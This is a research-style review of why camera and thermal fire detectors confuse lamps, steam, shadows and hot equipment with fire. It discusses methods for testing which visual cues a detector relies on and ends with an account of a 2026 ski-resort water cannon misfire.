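At night, many surveillance cameras switch to near-infrared light, which lies just beyond the red end of the visible range, and produce a grey picture. A detector can then use brightness, shape and texture, but not colour. A distant flame and a distant street lamp can both appear as a white blob with a soft edge.

Nguyễn and Lương (2025), in *Detection Fire in Camera RGB-NIR*, name street lamps, vehicle lights, neon signs and reflections as things that detectors mistake for fire at night. They began with 3,306 training images and 286 test images, taken from YouTube and from surveillance cameras at petrol stations, residential areas and fire drills. They then expanded the training set to 26,403 images by converting colour pictures of fire to greyscale. This raised their detector's score only slightly, from about 0.60 to 0.62 on a strict version of mAP that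 also requires closely fitting boxes.

Nguyễn and Lương judged greyscale copies to be 80–90% similar to near-infrared pictures, but lamps can look different in the two. A white LED gives off very little near-infrared and a flame gives off a great deal, so an LED that looks as bright as the fire in a greyscale copy may look dim to a real night camera. Training on such copies could teach the network the wrong relation between lamps and flames. The added pictures were also pictures of fire, so they provided few examples of the headlights and street lamps that cause false alarms.

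The researchers propose a second network that re-examines boxes with scores below 0.6. It would not catch a lamp that scores 0.8, and they had not yet evaluated the two networks together. They report that the detector still often marks harmless objects as fire in blurred or poor footage, but give no false alarm rate. In a single frame, a distant lamp that fills a few grey pixels probably does look like fire. A nearby headlight has a sharp round rim that distinguishes it from fire, so a more plausible explanation for that error is that the detector has learned to associate brightness with fire. The study doesn't separate these two causes.

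### Steam, fog and moving shadows

The fine particles in smoke and the water droplets in steam plumes both scatter light. In an image, smoke and steam have soft edges and little colour, drift with the wind and blur whatever is behind them. White smoke and steam can be exactly the same colour. Fog and low cloud look similar but cover a larger area. A moving shadow resembles black smoke because it is a dark patch that travels across the background.

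The best industrial evidence comes from a group at Carnegie Mellon University that filmed coke plants in Pittsburgh to document air pollution. Their software, like a fire detector, had to tell smoke from steam. The version in *Industrial Smoke Detection and Visualization* (Hsu, Dille and colleagues, 2016) used hand-written rules. It compared each frame with the median of the latest 60, looked for regions where texture and brightness had changed, and discarded those whose colour, size or shape did not suit smoke. One rule discarded very light regions because steam is usually white.

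Over nine days in May 2015, the program found most of the smoke, but fewer than half of its detections were right. Adding up the daily counts shows how much of this was due to steam:

| Frames included | Correct detections | False detections |
|---|---|---|
| All daytime frames | 180 | 209 |
| Frames with steam removed | 170 | 109 |

Removing the steam frames cut false detections by 100 and correct ones by only 10. The other main source of error was fast-moving shadows on windy days with broken cloud. Some of the removed frames may also have contained shadows, but few studies in this field come as close to testing what causes false detections.

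Hsu and colleagues had written the program's rules themselves, so they could also explain its errors. The program could filter out steam only if the plume was large, the wind was slow and steady, and the source was in the picture. Steam that was thin or broken up by wind produced nearly the same pixel values as white smoke.

A few years later, Hsu, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained a network in *Project RISE*, using 12,567 daytime clips from 19 views at three sites. Various types of steam were the main distraction. Each clip compresses about six minutes into 36 small frames. Volunteers and researchers labelled each clip by whether it showed smoke, and 41% did.

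They split the clips into training and test sets in six ways. Five splits tested the network on views it had not trained on, always including the four views from the two smaller sites. The sixth tested it on later days instead. The table gives the results of their best network. Recall is the share of smoke clips that the network found, and the F-score combines precision and recall.

| Test clips | Precision | Recall | F-score |
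|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen views, average of five splits | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Unseen views, hardest split | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Later days | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

On average, the network's detections were almost as reliable on unseen views as on later days, but it missed more smoke clips on the unseen views. A site owner who moved such a detector to a new camera and checked only for false alarms from steam would not notice the extra misses. The table gives no separate error rate for steam, so it can't show how much of the 2016 problem remained.

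Movement should help distinguish steam from smoke, because steam evaporates as it mixes with dry air while smoke drifts on. Hsu and colleagues tested how much their standard network used movement by training a version of it on clips with the frames in random order. Its average F-score was 0.80, compared with 0.82 for the original. A version that received only the motion between frames reached 0.58. The standard network evidently gained little from frame order and relied mostly on the plume's appearance, which is what steam and white smoke have most in common. This doesn't prove that steam caused its false detections. Heat maps of the regions that influenced the best network might have helped show the cause, but the published examples show only clips that it classified correctly.

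People could use more of the information in the clips. Many volunteers mislabelled smoke at first, so the team added a tutorial on how smoke differs from steam. In a sample of 720 clips, the researchers agreed with 98% of the smoke labels that volunteers then gave. Trained viewers with six minutes of footage therefore seldom mistake steam for smoke, although the two may well look alike in a single frame.

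Datasets also differ in what they count as smoke. *Multiple Categories Of Visual Smoke Detection Database* (2022) deals with plants that inject steam to help burn off exhaust gas. White smoke there is a warning, because it means that there is too much steam and that gas is escaping unburnt. According to Project RISE's comparison of public collections, some treat steam as smoke. A detector trained on such labels learns to mark steam, which becomes a spurious cue on sites where steam is harmless.

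More recent work has focused on the shortage of industrial images. *Bridging Synthetic and Real-World Domains* (2025) reports that models trained on natural smoke do poorly at industrial sites, where smoke can be black, grey or brown and is generally more translucent. It adds that SMOKE5K, an existing dataset, consists mainly of synthetic and wildfire smoke. Hsu and Touska's *IJmond Industrial Smoke Segmentation Dataset* (2026) provides 900 images with the smoke outlined by hand and 2,074 crops, 965 of which show no smoke. With the outlines, a developer can check whether a network marks the smoke or the steam beside it, which isn't possible with Project RISE's yes-or-no labels.

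Most of the evidence on fog and cloud comes from open country. For example, Sandireddy's worst false alarms include a foggy forest and mountain clouds. In a still picture, fog and cloud may look like smoke.

### Hot equipment in thermal images

A thermal camera records the long-wave infrared that surfaces give off according to their temperature, so hot objects can trigger false alarms, whatever their colour. A lamp can cause one only if it is warm. Al Rashdan and colleagues mention computers, heaters and light sources, and earlier infrared studies found false alarms from sun-heated ground and industrial hot spots.

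In *Addressing false alarms from high-voltage structures in subpixel fire detection*, Galván-Hernández, Araña-Pulido and colleagues (2025) studied power lines and towers in the view of wildfire cameras. In one example, a burning patch of 3 square metres reached nearly 864 °C, but from 1,600 metres away its hottest pixel read only 30 °C, while the surrounding terrain averaged 39 °C. The reading was low because the fire filled only a small part of a pixel and the air between the fire and the camera weakened its signal. A power line close to the camera, heated by its current and by the weather, can easily look hotter than such a distant fire.

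The power line is a look-alike because the resemblance is in the signal itself, so the error can be explained without any fault in the training images. The study trained a network to find power lines and towers so that a fire system could ignore them. The network found 71% of the lines and 74% of the towers. The study did not run a fire detector, so it gives no false alarm rate.

Masking part of the picture can hide a fire. When Galván-Hernández and colleagues added artificial fires two pixels from a structure, the masked area hid at least half of the fire's signal in about 7% of cases. This fell to about 4% at three pixels and about 3% at four. Distances on an industrial site are much shorter, so a fire would fill more pixels and stand out better, but more hot machinery would also be in view.

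### Fires that lack the usual cue

There is much less evidence about the opposite error, in which a detector misses a fire because the usual cue is absent. A clean test would use an otherwise ordinary fire that lacks one cue, such as a pale blue alcohol flame or a large fire in bright daylight. The available results are less direct, and most have another possible explanation.

In the 2019 Idaho study, a rule that used only colour raised no false alarms but missed 12 of the 31 fire videos (39%). Most of these fires were probably too small for the rule rather than the wrong colour. The rule required flame-coloured pixels to fill at least 1% of the frame, in more than half of the frames. The combined system used the same kind of colour rule but required only 300 flame-coloured pixels, which is less than 0.02% of the largest frames, and it missed no fires.

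Colour more clearly caused errors in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*. Its filters wrongly rejected many images in which the detector had correctly found fire or smoke, and the colour filter accounted for 54% of these rejections. That filter was hand-written, so its errors don't show that the network itself depended on colour.

Fires can also be harder to detect when they move little. The 2019 Idaho report describes a 2018 detector that analysed motion across frames and did worse on very slow-moving fires, especially distant ones.

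Smoke without visible flame is the most important case for early warning, because a smouldering fire may show nothing else. With thresholds set to catch 95% of all images with fire or smoke, Sandireddy's two detectors caught only 91.8% and 91.4% of images with smoke alone, but more than 99% of images with both smoke and fire. The detectors may have relied on flames, but faint smoke is also harder to see. The lowest-scoring images included a faint plume in haze and a tiny fire on the horizon at sunset, which a person could easily miss too.

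## How can one test which cue a detector is using?

Testing usually starts with a saliency map, which estimates how much each part of an image contributed to the detector's output. These maps are quick to make but easy to misread. Changing the scene and recording whether the alarm changes takes more work, but it reveals much more about what the detector relies on.

### Maps from inside the network

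*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of the most common methods. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps. Each is a coarse grid whose values show how strongly some learned pattern is present in each part of the image. Let A_k(i, j) be the value of feature map k in cell (i, j), Z the number of cells, and y the network's score for fire. Grad-CAM computes

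- α_k = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂A_k(i, j), summed over all cells
- map(i, j) = max(0, Σ α_k × A_k(i, j)), summed over all feature maps

The derivative measures how much the fire score would change if the value in that cell changed slightly, so α_k is the average influence of pattern k on the score. The map has high values where influential patterns are strong. Taking the maximum with zero hides the regions that lower the score.

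Suppose one feature map responds to orange and has a weight of 0.5, while another responds to straight edges and has a weight of −0.2. In a cell that covers a lamp, their values are 4 and 1, so the map shows 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. In a cell that covers a steel rack, their values are 0 and 3, so the sum is −0.6, which the map shows as 0. The viewer sees a bright spot on the lamp but cannot tell that it came from orange, because the map shows only the weighted sum of the feature maps.

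The grid also limits the detail. For a 640-pixel image, the coarsest feature maps of a YOLO detector usually have 20 × 20 cells, so a distant flame and the lamp beside it can fall into the same cell.

Grad-CAM was made for networks that give one answer per image, but a detector gives many boxes. When Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied it to the detector YOLOv3 in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, it highlighted all objects of similar categories at once. If a detector had marked both a flame and a spotlight as fire, such a map could not explain the box on the spotlight separately.

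### Masking parts of the image

Petsiuk and his co-authors proposed D-RISE, which explains one box at a time. It needs only the images that go into the detector and the boxes that come out, so a site owner could use it on a purchased product, provided that the product accepts test images and returns its boxes and scores. It works in four steps:

1. Make about 5,000 random masks. Each begins as a 16 × 16 grid in which every cell has an even chance of staying visible or turning black. The program enlarges the grid to the size of the image, with soft edges, and shifts it by a random amount.
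2. Run the detector on the image under each mask.
3. For each mask, find the box that best matches the original one. The match is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1: the overlap of the two boxes, the similarity of their class scores, and the network's score for there being any object in the new box.
4. Add up the masks, each multiplied by its best match.

Suppose a detector has marked a forklift's beacon as fire. If a mask leaves the beacon visible, the best box might have an overlap of 0.9, a class similarity of 1 and an object score of 0.8, which multiply to a match of 0.72. If the mask covers the beacon, the match might fall to 0.02. Over thousands of masks, the beacon's pixels receive more weight than the rest.

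For YOLOv3 this took about 70 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics card. Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues (2024), in *On the black-box explainability of object detection models*, tried to use fewer masks on images of industrial robot cells. Their masks follow the outlines of regions in the picture instead of a grid, and they found this a promising alternative when only a few masks can be used.

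A tester can also use D-RISE to examine a missed fire. The tester draws a box around the flame, and D-RISE maps the image regions that would support that box. If the map highlights the flame, the detector responded to it but gave it too low a score, or a later processing step discarded the box. If no region stands out, the detector has probably not learned to recognise that kind of flame.

The best evidence that D-RISE can expose a spurious cue comes from a test in which researchers planted one. They put a coloured dot at one top corner of every bounding box around a fire hydrant or stop sign in a large photo collection, then trained YOLOv3 on the altered photos. On unaltered test images, the detector's average precision fell by about 11% for hydrants and 13% for stop signs. When the researchers moved the dot away from a hydrant, the detector sometimes marked bare background as a hydrant,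 and the D-RISE map highlighted the dot. The average map for all hydrants also had a bright spot at the corner. However, the test doesn't show that D-RISE would expose a cue such as warm light in a loading bay, which is not small, sharply bounded or separate from the object being detected.

### What maps have shown on fire models

*Two-Stage Framework for Efficient UAV-Based Wildfire Video Analysis with Adaptive Compression* (Bai, Ju and colleagues, 2025) applies Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, to four detectors meant for drones, using three example images. In one image of a fire, the map for plain YOLOv8 highlighted the flames and much of the sky and vegetation. A version with an extra module that reweights the feature maps highlighted almost only the flames. YOLOv9's map showed scattered spots across the sky and plants. In an image of smoke, its map was almost entirely dark, with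 only a faint response on grass in the foreground.

Despite these differences, the box scores (mAP) of the four detectors lay between 65.8% and 66.2%. YOLOv9, which had the least convincing maps, scored slightly higher than plain YOLOv8. YOLOv9 may depend on the background, a fault that a test set with the same background would hide. Alternatively, the maps may describe the detectors badly. Replacing the sky in the three images and rerunning the detectors would have helped to decide between these explanations, but Bai and colleagues did not try it.

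A map can also leave out evidence that the network uses. *WISE* (2026), a study of aerial smoke detection, found that Grad-CAM maps tend to concentrate on the most distinctive part of a plume and cover the rest poorly. Maps that highlight the flames in images of fire are also weak evidence that a model will avoid false alarms. The model in *Real-Time Aerial Fire Detection on Resource-Constrained Devices Using Knowledge Distillation* (2025) mistook clouds for smoke, even though its maps highlighted the flames in the paper's examples.

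### A map shows where, not what

If a saliency map highlights a lamp, the detector may be responding to the lamp's colour, brightness, round outline or contrast with a dark wall, and the map can't separate these cues because they occupy the same pixels. A map that highlights a flame is likewise limited evidence that the detector recognises flames, since a detector that responds to any orange patch would produce the same map. Maps that separate colours help somewhat. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (2020) extends the random-mask method to do this, though for models that classify whole images.

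Overall brightness is even harder to test by masking, because covering one part of a night scene leaves the rest as dark as before. D-RISE's black masks also darken the image, so if the spurious cue is an orange patch in dark surroundings, some of them will strengthen it.

### Do maps follow the model or the image?

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) raised a more basic objection in *Feature salience*. They trained some networks with a reason to use a certain cue and others without one, then checked whether the maps could be used to tell the two groups apart.

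One experiment used 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs, with three versions of the training set. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it gave no information about the animal. The third had no watermark. The researchers then gave every network the same test images with and without the watermark, and computed maps with five common methods.

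When a picture contained a watermark, the watermark's area received about twice the average importance, whichever training set the network had seen, compared with about the average for the same area when there was no watermark. The presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in importance, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%. Many of the maps resembled the output of a simple edge filter, which contains no trained model.

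The lightness experiment is closer to the problem of fire cameras. It used 30,000 photographs, half of animals and half of vehicles. To link lightness to class, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. For a set without this link, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. In the baseline set, every picture had the same symmetrical distribution of lightness, centred on the middle of the range. The table gives the chance, in per cent, that a network correctly ranks a random pair of images, one from each class; guessing would give 50.

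| Training images | Tested with lightness linked | Tested with lightness unlinked | Tested on baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightness linked | 96.8 | 64.3 | 87.0 |
| Lightness unlinked | 89.2 | 89.1 | 89.6 |
| Baseline | 87.5 | 87.7 | 89.8 |

The network trained on linked images had the best result in the first column and by far the worst in the second, where a quarter of the vehicles were dark and so fit its rule for animals. It clearly relied on lightness. A fire detector might do the same if it were trained on fires filmed at night and fire-free scenes filmed by day.

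The maps did not reveal this. The researchers had stored lightness in its own channel, separate from hue and saturation, so a method could assign importance to it directly. But lightness's share of the importance depended mainly on how bright the test image was. The share was higher for brightened images than for darkened ones, whether or not the network relied on lightness. Deconvolution, one of the five methods, was a partial exception, but training changed its maps only slightly.

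Caution is also needed when a map describes the network correctly, because a network may use an uninformative feature to remove noise from an informative one. For example, a fire detector could measure the brightness of the room in order to discount it, and a map might then highlight the lamps. Preventing the detector from using brightness this way would make it worse.

Clark and colleagues tested one kind of network on whole-image classification, and they included neither Grad-CAM nor D-RISE. D-RISE measures changes in the detector's output, so it should be less prone to highlighting something the detector ignores. Petsiuk and colleagues also checked that their maps became unintelligible when they replaced the detector's weights with random numbers. That test is easier to pass, because it shows only that the maps depend on the network in some way, not that they differ between two well-trained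 networks when only one relies on the cue. Until someone runs that comparison on fire detectors, a map is best used to choose what to test next. If it highlights the recorder's time stamp, the tester can test the detector with the stamp removed. Even if it highlights the flame, the detector's use of colour still needs testing.

### Finding a recurring cue among many maps

Nobody can carefully inspect thousands of relevance maps, and a cue that appears in one image in twenty is easy to miss. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps into groups.

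SpRAy begins with a map for every image, made by a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. This method divides the network's output score among the units of the layer below according to their contributions, then repeats the division layer by layer until each pixel has a share. SpRAy shrinks the maps and measures how alike each pair is. Delzer and Bender give a common formula for the similarity of maps h_i and h_j:

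s_ij = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² ÷ 2σ²)

Identical maps have a similarity of 1, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls as maps diverge. A clustering program then treats the maps as a network linked by similarity and searches for groups with strong links within them and weak links between them. A person examines a few images from each group. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025), which applied SpRAy to brain scans, also computed the average map of each group.

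Lapuschkin and colleagues obtained four groups for the pictures of horses. The maps centred on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and similar surroundings in another, and on the copyright tag in the remaining two, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones. Using SpRAy, the researchers also found a cue that they had missed when they inspected the maps by eye. A second network recognised aeroplanes partly by the strips that the software had added to make the pictures square. In aeroplane pictures, these strips were mostly plain blue. Changing how the software filled them strongly affected the network's output.

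The same procedure should work well for time stamps or lens marks in fire images from fixed cameras, because these always appear in the same place. Lamps appear in different places, so their maps may not form a group unless the tester first crops each map to the detector's box. Delzer and Bender recommend computing maps in deeper layers of the network for cues that overlap, such as a texture and a colour cast, because the two may be easier to separate there. They also found that SpRAy works poorly on complex cues and very rare groups, which in fire data may include fires without the usual glow.

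Clark and colleagues also tested layer-wise relevance propagation, with the settings that had exposed the copyright tag. So pictures with a conspicuous tag could form a group even if the network ignored the tag. An experiment by Lapuschkin and colleagues settled whether their first classifier used the tag to recognize horses. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the classifier's score for "horse" fell considerably, while the score of a neural network that did not rely on the tag barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the first classifier's answer changed from car to horse.

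### Crossing flame and cue

The same logic applies to testing fire detectors. The tester prepares four versions of each scene: one with a flame and the suspected cue, one with only the flame, one with only the cue, and one with neither. Everything else stays the same. Suppose the cue is a warm lamp beside a dock door, and the tester has 100 scenes. The alarm rates below are invented.

| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
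|---|---|---|
| Flame | 96% | 70% |
| No flame | 35% | 2% |

The cue effect is the mean change in the alarm rate when the cue is added and the flame stays as it is:

cue effect = ½ × [(96 − 70) + (35 − 2)] = 29.5 percentage points

The two differences describe separate faults. Without a flame, the lamp raises the alarm rate by 33 points, all of them false alarms. With a flame, it raises the rate by 26 points, which is a fault because the system misses 30% of the fires when the lamp is off, compared with only 4% when it is on. The corresponding flame effect is ½ × [(96 − 35) + (70 − 2)] = 64.5 points, so the detector recognises flames but also relies on the lamp.

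An ordinary test set could miss this problem. If fire and warm light were linked in it as they were in the training images, it would contain almost no examples of the two versions of the scene that reveal the problem, and the developer would see little more than the 96% and the 2%.

If the lamp triggered alarms by itself in 35% of scenes, regardless of whether the detector had recognised the flame, it would trigger alarms for about a third of the 30 missed fires. The alarm rate with both present would then be about 80%. The observed rate of 96% suggests that in many scenes neither the flame nor the lamp was enough alone, but the two together were. Because the alarm rule uses only the highest-scoring box, scores from separate boxes cannot add up, so the lamp must be raising the score of the box around the flame. The tester can check this scene by scene, because each scene exists in all four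 versions.

Because the mean gives equal weight to scenes with and without fire, it can hide opposite effects. If a lamp raises the false alarm rate by 30 points but also dazzles the camera, raising the missed-fire rate by 30 points, its cue effect is zero. Testers should therefore report both differences alongside the mean. To predict the false alarm rate at a particular site, they also need to know how often the cue occurs there. For example, if a lamp is on in 40% of fire-free frames, and the false alarm rate is 35% with it on and 2% with it off, the overall rate is 0.4 × 35 + 0.6 × 2 = 15.2%.

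The figures also depend on the threshold, so it helps to record the change in score too. Even 100 scenes give only a rough estimate. If switching the lamp on started a false alarm in 34 fire-free scenes and stopped one in another, the net increase of 33 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way. A hundred frames from one video would provide much less information than a hundred different scenes.

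A large cue effect shows that the detector uses the cue, but not that it is wrong to do so. The glow in the unlit cable tunnel, for example, was good evidence of fire.

### Edited pictures and staged scenes

The cheapest way to obtain the four versions is to edit pictures. Which edit is suitable depends on the cue:

- For colour, the tester can change a lamp from orange to white while keeping its brightness.
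- For a night scene, the tester can brighten the whole picture, though this also alters the contrast of the flame.
- For a lamp or a time stamp, the tester can cover it with a matching piece of background. With a fixed camera, this can come from a real frame in which the lamp was off.

Developers can also make the changes with an image generator and then use the counterfactual images for retraining. The generator may alter more than intended, so someone has to compare the edited images with the originals before using them.

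Any edit can add a new cue. A pasted flame can have the same hard edges and mismatched compression as pasted smoke, and it may cast no light on the floor. To help measure the effect of such flaws, the tester can make a sham edit with the same software and settings, such as cutting out the lamp and pasting it back, or replacing a piece of wall with another piece of the same wall. If sham edits raise the alarm rate in fire-free scenes from 2% to 12%, about 10 of the 33 percentage points in the example may come from the editing. Rendered scenes, such as the warehouse that O'Hara built in a game engine, avoid pasted edges, but results on rendered flames may not carry over to real ones.

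Testing with real lamps avoids the need to edit images. A tester can leave the camera where it is and switch a lamp on and off many times, as someone did in the Navy tests of 2004. Comparing a warm bulb with a white one of the same brightness would separate the effect of colour from that of brightness. Real lamps also produce effects that an editor might forget to add. When a lamp comes on, many cameras darken the rest of the picture to compensate, which may change the score of a flame elsewhere in the frame. The lamp tests themselves don't require a fire, so any site can measure the bottom row of the table safely and cheaply.

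The top row needs a controlled test fire, such as a small pan of fuel supervised by a fire crew. Because a fire changes as it burns, the tester should switch the lamp on and off during each burn and compare neighbouring periods, instead of burning one pan with the lamp on and another with it off. The number of burns will still be small, and a pan fire may not look much like burning pallets or cable insulation.

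Live trials of fire detectors usually test whether the detector works, not which cue it uses. *Detecting Wildfires on UAVs with Real-time Segmentation Trained by Larger Teacher Models* (2024) describes drone flights at real forest burns, where the detector found smoke from 1.4 to 9.7 kilometres away in scenes very different from the training images. This is good evidence that the detector does not depend on the training backgrounds. But nobody varied the light or the surroundings while keeping the smoke the same, so the trial cannot rule out other cues. Published trials that test real flames and staged lamps in every combination seem to be lacking.

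### Proving a property instead of sampling it

A test with lamps covers only the brightness levels that the tester tries. Formal verification can prove mathematically that a network meets a requirement for every value in a range. A verification program calculates limits on the network's output over the whole range. If the lower limit meets the requirement, the proof is complete. If not, the program divides the problem into smaller parts until it completes the proof, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

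In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) applied this to an airborne infrared system for detecting wildfires, in a project between the Hebrew University and the defence company Elbit Systems. One network picks out suspicious regions and a second network scores them. The researchers verified properties of the second network, which receives two frames of 25 × 25 pixels, an earlier one without fire and the current one.

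The first property was that a stronger fire signal should not lower the score. Let b₁ and b₂ be the two background frames, t the pattern of a fire, α its strength and f the network's score. The requirement is

f(b₁, b₂ + α × t) ≥ f(b₁, b₂ + t) for every α from 1 to 2

The program checked this for 2,011 combinations of background and fire, each within five minutes. It proved the property for 1,134 (56%) and found counterexamples for the other 877 (44%), where some fire up to twice as strong would receive a lower score than the original. This is a surprising weakness, but the detector may not miss the stronger fire, because the lower score may still be above the threshold.

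The other property concerned blur. A distant fire is smaller than a pixel, and the optics spread its signal over a patch of 5 × 5 pixels in a way that differs slightly from one sensor to the next. The score had to stay at or above the threshold for every permitted position, blur and strength of the fire. With four quantities to vary instead of one, this was much harder to check:

| Result | Stronger signal | Blur |
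|---|---|---|
| Proved | 1,134 | 548 |
| Counterexample found | 877 | 212 |
| No answer within the time limit | 0 | 1,251 |

The time limit for blur was four hours per case. The paper gives 1,698 blur cases in its set-up but 2,011 in its results, so the shares are uncertain. The blur proofs depend on a small network that imitates the sensor manufacturer's blur function. Refaeli and colleagues report that this network's errors are smaller than the sensor's noise, but they had not yet verified the network.

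Each proof covers one recorded background and does not apply to other backgrounds or to the network that selects the regions. For spurious cues, the larger gap is that every case contained a planted fire. The project examined only the row of the flame-by-cue table with a flame, and it varied the fire's own signal. A detector could pass both checks and still raise an alarm at every sun-heated roof. The researchers addressed false alarms by measurement rather than proof, setting the threshold from recordings of flights without fire.

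The method could be extended to such a cue. With c as the infrared pattern of a hot roof, β its strength and τ the threshold, the requirement would be

f(b₁, b₂ + β × c) < τ for every β from 0 to some maximum

This has the same form as the requirement on signal strength and also varies only one quantity, so it might be about as easy to check on the same network. The tester would have to suspect the roof beforehand and describe it as a pattern of pixels. For a lamp in a colour image, the description would have to include the lamp's glow on the walls and the change in the camera's exposure. A network for colour images would also be much larger. The veriFIRE network has 92,481 adjustable weights, while YOLOv8n, one of the smallest detectors in common use, has about three million.

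## How do such failures come to light on a working site?

People can test for a spurious cue only once they suspect a particular one, such as a lamp or a hot roof. On a working site, false alarms usually lead them to it, because someone has to deal with each alarm. Other errors are easier to overlook, including alarms that go off during a real fire but for the wrong reason. If the system misses a small fire, staff may put the fire out without thinking of the camera.

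### Which errors people notice

Real fires are too rare for a site's owner to measure quickly how many the system misses. Suppose a site has one fire in view of a camera every two years. To show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than one fire in ten, the owner would need 29 fires without a miss (0.9 to the 29th power is just under 0.05), which would take 58 years. Twenty such sites could pool their records and reach 29 fires in about three years, but the result would hold only if their cameras and surroundings were similar enough for one miss rate to apply to them all.

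When a person or a ceiling detector reports a fire in view of a camera, the owner can check the recording to see whether the camera system also raised an alarm. If it did so for 9 of 12 such fires, its estimated detection rate is 75%. This estimate is probably too high, because large fires are easier to detect and small ones may be missing from the list. Some of the nine alarms may also have been triggered by something other than the fire or its smoke, which the owner can find out only if the site kept the boxes and scores as well as the time of each alarm.

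### From an error rate to a day's alarms

Suppose a detector has a false alarm rate of 2.4% per image, about what Sandireddy's YOLOv8n had on D-Fire at a threshold of 0.25. If it analyses one frame a second, about 2,070 of the 86,400 frames it processes each day would trigger a false alarm, or one every 42 seconds on average.

This is not a forecast, partly because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A lamp that triggers the detector in one frame will probably trigger it in the next, so 2,070 frames with alarms could come from one lamp that is on for 35 minutes or from 2,070 separate glints. The errors may also be unevenly spread across cameras. If one camera in 42 faced a lamp that triggered the detector all day and the other 41 never gave a false alarm, the average would still be 2.4%.

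The site's cameras also see different scenes from those in the benchmark. Many of D-Fire's harmless images show things that resemble fire or smoke, so a warehouse camera that faces a blank wall for most of the night would have a lower false-alarm rate. A camera that faces a steam vent could have a much higher one.

A hypothetical day at one camera shows how the different rates relate. A forklift parks in view for half an hour with its beacon on, and the beacon triggers the detector in 1,620 of the 1,800 frames. Low sun triggers it in 420 consecutive frames, and 34 brief reflections trigger it in one frame each. The system combines frames that trigger the detector less than a minute apart into one alarm.

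| Measure | Result for this day |
|---|---|
| Per frame | 2,074 of 86,400 harmless frames, or 2.4% |
| Per event, here forklift visits | 1 of 20 visits, or 5% |
| Per camera-day | 36 separate alarms |
| Share of all alarms | 36 of 36, or 100%, because there was no fire |

The rate per frame allows a rough comparison with benchmarks. The rate per event helps investigators find a cue, because they can ask what was different about the one forklift visit that triggered an alarm. The rate per camera-day determines the workload. Twenty cameras like this one would produce 720 alarms a day, and checking them at two minutes each would take 24 hours. That rate also depends on how the system groups frames. Without the one-minute rule, the beacon alone could have triggered up to 181 separate alarms, because 180 of its frames fell below the threshold and each could have separated one alarm from the next.

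The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on how common fires are. More than half of D-Fire's test images show fire or smoke, so only about 2% of YOLOv8n's alarms there were false at the 0.25 threshold. A site with 20 cameras, each giving one false alarm a week, would have 1,040 false alarms a year. If it had one real fire a year, 99.9% of its alarms would be false. With a hundredth as many false alarms, the share would still be about 91%. A high share of false alarms is therefore normal where fires are rare, and it doesn't show how many fires the detector misses.

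### The water cannon at Wanlong

The cause of a failure may be unclear even when the failure is obvious. Around noon on 19 November 2026, a water cannon under the ceiling of a dining area at the Wanlong ski resort in Hebei, China, began to spray. Cannons of this type automatically locate a fire and aim a jet of water at it. In videos that spread online, the jet hit a barbecue stall's sign showing a picture of burning charcoal. Viewers joked that the AI couldn't tell a picture from a real flame, and some outlets, including the Indian news site Asianet Newsable, reported that explanation as fact.

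The most detailed early account is the Yangtse Evening Post's (扬子晚报) *河北万龙滑雪场餐厅一喷淋意外启动* (2026), published that evening. A customer told the newspaper that the water started soon after her lamb skewer went on the grill. Someone who had posted a video said that the spraying began when the stall turned on its hotplate, and only later seemed to be aimed at the picture.

A source at the resort told the newspaper that an internal check had found the system reacted to heat from a charcoal stove behind the sign, not to the picture. Staff shut the cannon off, cleared up the water in about 20 minutes and changed the angle of the stove. Nobody was hurt. A few hours earlier, 苗 (2026) had reported in the Beijing News (*一滑雪场餐饮区消防水炮意外喷水，雪场称系后厨烧烤触发*) that staff blamed the kitchen barbecue and said most of the water had gone towards the kitchen.

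The timing supports the resort's explanation, since the picture presumably stayed the same when the cooking started, while the heat and smoke behind it changed. Videos from other angles also support the explanation, according to *多方回应消防水炮误喷假火招牌 AI识别引热议* (2026), an article on the news portal China.com (中华网). They show a smoking grill behind the sign and the cannon swinging up and down instead of aiming only at the sign.

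The cannon's sensor type is less clear. Antipov (2026) notes in *Весь интернет решил, что ИИ принял картинку за огонь* that the resort did not specify it. China.com says the cannon had AI vision and that such devices combine vision with infrared. 許, writing for the Hong Kong outlet HK01 in *AI誤判？河北餐廳消防水炮猛噴招牌惹笑話 解釋稱感應到後方炭爐*, relays another outlet's report that the resort and the fire department called it an infrared system that does not recognise images. Both articles attribute the heat explanation to the fire department as well as the resort, but neither quotes a named official.

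HuffPost Greece's *Κίνα* gives a third version, without naming a source, in which heat sensors reacted to the stove and a camera then searched for the fire and settled on the sign. If so, the stove set off the alarm and the picture on the sign determined where the water was aimed. Changing the stove's angle might prevent a repeat whether this version or the resort's is correct, so a lack of further incidents would not show which is right.

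The videos show where the water landed but not what the sensor measured. The cannon's log might identify the trigger if it recorded which sensor responded and where the system located the fire. Otherwise, the resort could shut off the water supply and run the system under three conditions: stove lit and sign covered, stove cold and sign visible, and stove lit and sign visible. Each time, it would note whether the cannon started and where it pointed.

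The source at the resort said the spraying was part of the system's normal operation. But even if the sensor worked as designed, the system sprayed a barbecue in a place where people grill food. Hot charcoal there is weak evidence of a dangerous fire, as is a plume of vapour over a power station.

### How to trace false alarms to a cue

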